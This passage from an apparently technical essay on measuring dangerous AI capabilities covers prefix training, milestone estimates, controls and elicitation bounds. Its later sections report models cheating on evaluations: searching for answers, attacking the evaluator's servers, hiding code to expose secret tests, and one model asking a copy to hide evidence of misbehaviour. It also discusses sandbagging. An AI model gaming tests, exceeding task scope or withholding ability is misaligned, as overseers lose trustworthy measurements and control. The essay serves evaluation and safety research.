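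Another possible explanation is that training stalled because a shorter prefix makes success rarer. If the success rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the evaluator needs about 100 times as many rollouts to get the same number of successes. To compare the copies fairly, the evaluator needs to give each one enough rollouts to reach a similar number of successes, or at least report how many each had. If that would take too much compute, the result remains ambiguous.

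The evaluator should then check whether the gain extends to tasks that share no content with the prefixes. After training the model on the intrusion, the evaluator could test it on networks with different software and flaws. If the model succeeds only where the same flaw reappears, it has probably learned that flaw from the expert. If it also succeeds on other flaws, copying is unlikely, since the prefixes contain none of the new solutions. POPE passed a version of this test in mathematics. Its gains extended to competition problems outside the training set, though the improvement there was often small.

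Wide transfer doesn't prove that the ability existed before training, because Sun and colleagues' model also solved new puzzles after learning a strategy it had never managed to use before. The amount of training needed also helps distinguish the two cases. Greenblatt and colleagues often unlocked a password-locked model with a single demonstration, and the ability then spread to other topics, whereas the model trained on the Manufactoria puzzles needed hundreds of steps. A large, broad improvement after very little training suggests a hidden ability, especially if a model known to lack the ability does not improve under the same training. Slow improvement is harder to interpret, because a narrow or resistant lock can also take a long time to undo.

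## What an elicited score proves, and under which conditions

An evaluator could try to avoid the dispute over teaching by not training the model on the task. Instead, the model would attempt the task with human help, and the evaluator would use the amount of help to estimate how often the model would succeed alone. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways of doing this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). In later tests, both methods tended to underestimate the model's success rate, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

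### Estimates from assisted attempts

The milestone method divides a task into subtasks that the model must complete in a fixed order. Each trial starts as if the model had already completed the earlier subtasks, using either a human-written solution or one of the model's own successful attempts. The evaluator measures how often the model completes each subtask from its starting point, then multiplies the rates:

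P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

Suppose a task has two milestones and the model passes each in one attempt out of 20. It completes the whole task once in 400 attempts, so 100 full attempts have a 22% chance of including a success. With 100 trials at each milestone, the evaluator would see about five successes at each and could multiply the two success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task. The variance of this estimate is about a tenth of the variance from 100 full attempts.

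*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten tasks in programming, mathematics and logic, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and compared the estimates with success rates measured directly from 100 full attempts at each task. When an attempt counted as a success only if the model submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the measured rate fell within the method's 97.5% confidence interval on nine tasks. When any attempt with the right final answer counted, the estimates were too low on all ten tasks, and the measured rate was outside the interval on seven of them.

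The estimates were too low because the method counts only one route to the answer. A person can solve crossword clues in almost any order, and a programmer can fix the faults in a large program in many orders. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a natural sequence, so they expect a larger error on realistic tasks.

A human-written starting point can also make the estimate too high. If the model's own work on the first subtask usually contains small faults, the model will do better on the second subtask when it starts from an expert's clean version than when it starts from its own.

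Expert best-of-N is for tasks on which milestones don't help. At each step, the model writes N possible next actions, and the evaluator sorts them by the probability the model assigns them. An expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the i-th action counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Picking the first action halves the estimate, and picking the third divides it by 12.

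The table gives the results for six of the ten tasks, in per cent.

| Task | Measured success rate (final answer) | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96 | 95.2 | 0.4 |
| Analysing a file of food sales | 95 | 76.9 | 5.5 |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 91 | 55.6 | 0.2 |
| Following puzzles through folders | 79 | 39.2 | 0.4 |
| Writing three linked scripts | 76 | 66.6 | 13.8 |
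| Editing and rerunning a program | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If an expert picks the first action at each of eight easy steps, the estimated success rate is 1/2⁸, or 0.4%. That is the estimate for the doubling task, which the model completes in 96% of attempts. Adding a trivial step, such as printing a line of text, would halve the estimate without making the task noticeably harder. An easy task with many steps can therefore need as many bits of help as a hard task with few steps, so no general formula can convert bits into success rates.

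These tests covered tasks that the models completed in at least 3% of attempts. Evaluators need the methods most when success is far rarer, but the estimates are then hard to check against a measured rate.

### When every assisted attempt fails

Sometimes the model fails every trial at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what such a record rules out. If the model passes each of k milestones with a small probability p, its chance of finishing the task within a large number B of attempts is roughly

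B × pᵏ if every failure sends it back to the beginning,

(B × p)ᵏ / k! if it keeps every milestone it has passed.

An attempt here means one try at one milestone. Suppose the model has failed ten trials at each of four milestones. If a failure sends it back to the beginning, the evaluator can say with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, the evaluator can make that claim for only ten attempts. An attacker who can save the state of a network intrusion after each success keeps the progress, so the 40 failed trials are weak evidence of what that attacker could achieve.

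Both figures assume that the model can't skip a milestone or take another route, although Højmark and colleagues found that other routes matter even on simple tasks. The figures also assume that the model is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than it was in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt. The test can't confirm this second assumption, which fails if the model withholds an ability from evaluators.

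Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show why the average success rate on each milestone is not enough to estimate success on the whole task. Suppose a task has two milestones. In one run out of ten, the model starts with a sound plan and passes both, and in the other nine it passes neither. Each milestone then has a 10% success rate from a fresh start. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 1% for the whole task, but the model completes it in 10% of runs.

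### Correcting for the prefix

Importance sampling is a more exact way to correct for help. The evaluator gives the model a prefix, checks whether the model goes on to show the behaviour, and weights each success by

P(the model writes the prefix itself) / P(the prefix source writes it).

The average of these weighted results is correct in principle if the source can produce every opening the model might write, but the estimate is usually far too low if the source rarely produces the model's most likely openings.

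EleutherAI, a research organisation, tried the method in 2026 on a rare behaviour in which a model exploits a flaw in the program that checks its code. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller gpt-oss model on examples of these exploits and saved copies of it as the behaviour became more common. To get natural prefixes, they trained another copy to write exploits without reasoning, then let it reason and took the opening words of what it wrote.

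In the earliest saved copy, the measured exploit rate was about 3 in 10,000, while the estimate was 3 in a billion. The measured rate is rough because it rests on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. In the last copy, the measured rate was 61% and the estimate was 110%, which is impossible for a probability.

The early estimates were too low because the prefixes described a deliberate exploit, which the model seldom attempted by itself. Most early exploits looked accidental, and the prefixes missed these. In one early copy, 35 of the 56 observed exploits came with reasoning that never mentioned exploiting anything.

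Human prefixes would make the problem worse. EleutherAI's most natural prefixes were only five words long, and the model's average log probability for them was −15.8, or a chance of about one in 7 million. An expert's opening may be hundreds of words long and in a style the model would not use, so the correction would reduce almost any guided score to nearly zero. The result would describe the model's chance of writing that particular text, not its chance of completing the task some other way.

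The change in the estimates from one copy to the next was more useful than their level. It correctly separated the six cases in which an exploit later became common from the ten in which it did not. But EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy test, because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other material.

Importance sampling can work well with better-matched samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 1,000 importance samples gave nearly the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary samples for most of the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. An evaluator who doesn't know how a model would carry out a dangerous task can't be confident of finding such well-matched samples.

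Training on prefixes and then testing without them avoids this correction, because the evaluator counts unaided successes. But to draw a conclusion about the model as it was before training, the evaluator must know how the same training affects other models.

### What controls add

A positive control is a model that is known to have the ability, and a negative control is one that is known to lack it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a result is evidence only to the extent that the procedure gives different results on the two. If q₁ is the rate at which elicitation succeeds on models with the ability, and q₀ the rate on models without it, then n independent failures multiply the odds that a model has the ability by

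[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

If the two rates are equal, the factor is 1 and the failures prove nothing, even if both rates are high.

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% belief that a model has a dangerous ability. The evaluator decides in advance what counts as a high score, then trains control models in exactly the same way as the model under test. In this invented example, 90% of the positive controls and 5% of the negative controls reach a high score. If the model under test also does, the probability that it had the ability is

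(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305, or about 89%.

If its score stays low, the probability is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.695, or about 4%.

Now suppose the evaluator uses longer prefixes and many models learn the task from them, so that 60% of the negative controls reach a high score.

| Result for the model under test | Negative controls succeed 5% of the time | Negative controls succeed 60% of the time |
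|---|---|---|
| High score | 89% | 39% |
| Low score | 4% | 10% |

With the longer prefixes, a high score barely changes the evaluator's initial belief of 30%. The success rate on positive controls is still 90%, so reporting only that figure would hide how much weaker the evidence has become.

Whether 4% is low enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing a dangerous model would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, release is justified only when the odds that the model is dangerous are at most 1 to L. If L is 100, a single low score isn't enough, because a 4% probability corresponds to odds of about 1 to 22. A second independent low score would be enough, since it would bring the odds to about 1 to 210. With the longer prefixes, the evaluator would need three low scores.

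Independent results are hard to get. Kaur warns against counting the steps of an adaptive test as separate trials, because each step depends on the ones before it. For the same reason, a training run is one trial even if it contains 32,000 rollouts. A second run with a new random seed is a better replication, but if both runs use the same misleading prefixes, those prefixes may cause both to fail.

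Evaluators also need enough controls to estimate the two rates. If one of 20 negative controls reaches a high score, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 25%, the upper end of a 95% interval. At that rate, a high score for the model under test would mean a probability of about 61% instead of 89%. Testing each control on several tasks helps less than it seems to, because results from the same model tend to be correlated. By a standard formula that Kaur gives, the effective number of results is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results per model and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten tasks on each of ten models and a correlation of 0.1, the 100 results are equivalent to about 53 independent ones.

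Password-locked models can serve as positive controls, though Redwood Research and others have raised doubts about artificial models. Kaur says that AI companies routinely build models with known abilities for reference but almost never report how often their elicitation succeeds on them. The success rate could also be misleading. If the model under test recognises that it is being tested and the controls don't, elicitation will work less well on it than it did on the controls.

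A good negative control is harder to find. A much smaller model lacks the ability, but it may also be too weak to learn from a prefix that would teach a larger one. The evaluator would then underestimate how often the training teaches the task. A better control has similar general ability but lacks the specific knowledge, perhaps because its developer removed the relevant documents before training. If no such model exists, the evaluator can assume a high q₀, which makes the conclusion from either result more cautious.

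This work is worth the expense if the procedure separates models with the ability from those without it well. In one of Kaur's illustrations, elicitation succeeds on 90% of the former and 10% of the latter. A single failure then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless answers on a fixed benchmark, if a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of the prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. Kaur assumed all four rates and did not measure them for any real procedure.

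### Two kinds of upper bound

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, adding tools or training it further. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most a model might do by itself if something it encounters in use triggers dangerous behaviour. The same training can serve both purposes, but the score means something different in each case.

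A team of testers can stand in for human attackers to put an upper bound on what those attackers could get the model to do. The bound holds if the team has at least as much skill, labour and equipment as the attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of terrorists acting alone and would probably be more skilled. An ability that the testers taught the model also counts if the attackers could have done the same training.

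Such a bound eventually goes out of date, because no team can match the combined efforts of everyone who will ever study a model, and better training methods may appear after the test. A developer that keeps the weights secure on its own servers can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and respond if the score reaches a dangerous level.

When a model acts by itself, with no attacker to supply the start of an expert's solution, the training stands in for an unknown trigger that might bring out the model's full ability. The bound is too high if the training teaches the model something new, and too low if it leads the model away from what it does best. If the bound is too low, the developer may release a model that can do more than the test showed.

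Redwood Research worries about this second error when people demonstrate a task, because a model's best strategy may not resemble a human one. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants. An expert might break into a network by studying one server carefully, while a model might do better by trying thousands of slightly different attacks on every server. A prefix of the expert's solution would make the careful approach more likely in training, and the evaluator might never see the model try the other approach.

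Reinforcement learning reduces this risk somewhat, because it rewards whatever works rather than resemblance to the expert. Setlur and colleagues' model abandoned the theorem in its prefix, but only for one it had occasionally mentioned from the start. If a model never tries its own best strategy during training, no reward can reinforce that strategy, and there may be too many possible strategies to search.

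An evaluator can reduce the risk further by training a separate copy of the model with prefixes from each of several experts who solve the task in different ways, and another copy without any prefix. The highest score among the copies is the most relevant for an upper bound. However, the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck, so the evaluator should retest the best copy on fresh tasks.

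### How cheating inflates a score

Even an unaided success on a new task may not show the ability the evaluator meant to test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat unprompted. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems other than the target or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

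One task was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model under test wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert, and AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and treats the counts as lower bounds, because that model may miss some cases. Staff also read transcripts for the scores AISI publishes.

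METR (2026) could not reliably measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

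The result depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer reports that, by that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Another estimate was 270 hours, or almost seven weeks of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

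Counting cheating attempts as failures, counting them as successes and discarding them can each bias the measured success rate. If a model succeeds without cheating in 20 of 100 attempts, cheats in 30 and fails in 50, these treatments give success rates of 20%, 50% and 29%, respectively. The 20% may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had not found a shortcut. The 29% is right only if the model was as likely to succeed without cheating on the tasks where it cheated as on the others. METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks when it discarded the cheating attempts.

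Reinforcement learning makes cheating more damaging. A grader that checks only whether the model obtained a secret file gives full reward for stealing the file from the test software, so training makes the theft more common. If the loophole is still open at the final test, the score is too high. If the evaluator has closed it by then, the score may be too low, because the model spent its training learning to steal the file instead of learning the task. Evaluators therefore have to look for cheating starting with the first successful rollouts, while they can still fix the task and restart.

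When an evaluator prepares a machine by replaying the first commands of an expert's solution, the expert's notes, command history or finished program might remain on it. A model that finds them can copy the rest of the solution. The evaluator should remove this material from the training environments and start the final test on machines that the expert never used.

Some cheating is worrying in its own right. A model that can break out of a test and attack the evaluator's servers has offensive hacking skill, whatever its score on the assigned task. Evaluators should report such an incident separately from the task score, which measures something else.

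### Conditions for a fair score

The table lists the conditions an evaluator needs before using a prefix-training score in a risk decision, and the mistake each one prevents.

| Condition | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Final test without a prefix | Crediting the model with the expert's part of the work |
| Held-out tasks in the final test | Mistaking a memorised answer or address for a skill |
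| Positive controls | Taking a failure of the method for a missing ability |
| Negative controls | Taking an ability that the training taught for one the model already had |
| Several prefix lengths | Missing an ability because the prefix was too short to produce any success, or giving away the solution because it was too long |
| Sound grader and a check for cheating | Counting shortcuts and convincing errors as successes |
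| Stated compute, attempts and expert time | Reading too much into a failure after little training, or treating an expensive success as cheap to repeat |
| Evidence against withholding | Taking a hidden ability for a missing one |

Some human help may be acceptable even in the final test. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note that an agent may fail because of an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a check that the user is human. They had an AI agent develop a simple iPhone application and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded after one avoidable intervention by a person, when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. Helping an agent past an unrelated obstacle shows more accurately what the model can do at its best, but it also makes the agent's work harder to separate from the person's.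 An evaluator who steps in should record exactly what happened and report the score with and without the assisted attempts.

Testing on held-out tasks can underestimate a model's capabilities if the model underperforms only on tasks left out of training. Redwood Research describes a developer who has ten dangerous tasks and randomly chooses five for training and five for testing. If a model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test set, where training never corrects the underperformance. Even if the model underperforms on three, there is about an 8% chance that all three are in the test set. The evaluator should therefore create several versions of each important task, so that training and testing both cover it with different details.

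Testing several prefix lengths can also provide evidence about whether a model is sandbagging. An honest model's success rate should fall as the prefix loses useful content, sometimes abruptly when it loses a decisive step. If the rate collapses when the evaluator removes the last few remaining words, and those words contain no useful information, the model may be responding to the presence of human text. A model that has learned to depend on the prefix could show the same pattern, so the collapse would justify further investigation but would not prove sandbagging.

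Redwood Research suggests other signs that a model isn't withholding ability. It does worse on harder problems than on easier ones, and its score fits the trend from earlier models. A sudden dip on one strategically important task would be suspicious. These checks are weaker for abilities that don't follow a smooth trend, or when nobody knows how difficult a task should be for a model. Redwood Research also proposed checking whether a model can think of sandbagging as a strategy, and wrote that models at the time were at most borderline capable of this. That is much less plausible for recent models. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR of attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

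Reports should give the number of attempts and the cost along with the score, because a single success shows that a model can do a task but not how often it succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success per dollar or pass@k for large k, alongside the best result. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading AI models and found only one harmful-output rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of harmful results and trials.

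How much a low score proves also depends on why the remaining attempts fail. METR (2024) recommended that evaluators first do basic elicitation, then judge which failures a little more work could fix. If most of the remaining attempts fail because of a formatting error or a misused tool, a more determined attacker could soon do better, and the low score gives little reassurance. If the model never finds a workable approach from a prefix of any length, the score is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability.

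Meeting all the conditions would be expensive. Training the model under test, one positive control and one negative control at four prefix lengths each takes 12 runs, and one control of each kind is too few to estimate a rate. An evaluator who can't afford all the runs could train the model under test first and use the result to choose which controls to run next.

How much a high score proves depends mainly on how often the negative controls succeed. In the example with a 30% starting belief, raising their success rate from 5% to 60% lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 89% to 39% after a high score. Lowering the positive controls' success rate from 90% to 50% only reduces it to 81%. After a low score, the positive controls matter more. The same drop in their success rate raises the probability from 4% to 18%, while the same increase in the negative controls' success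 rate raises it only to 10%.
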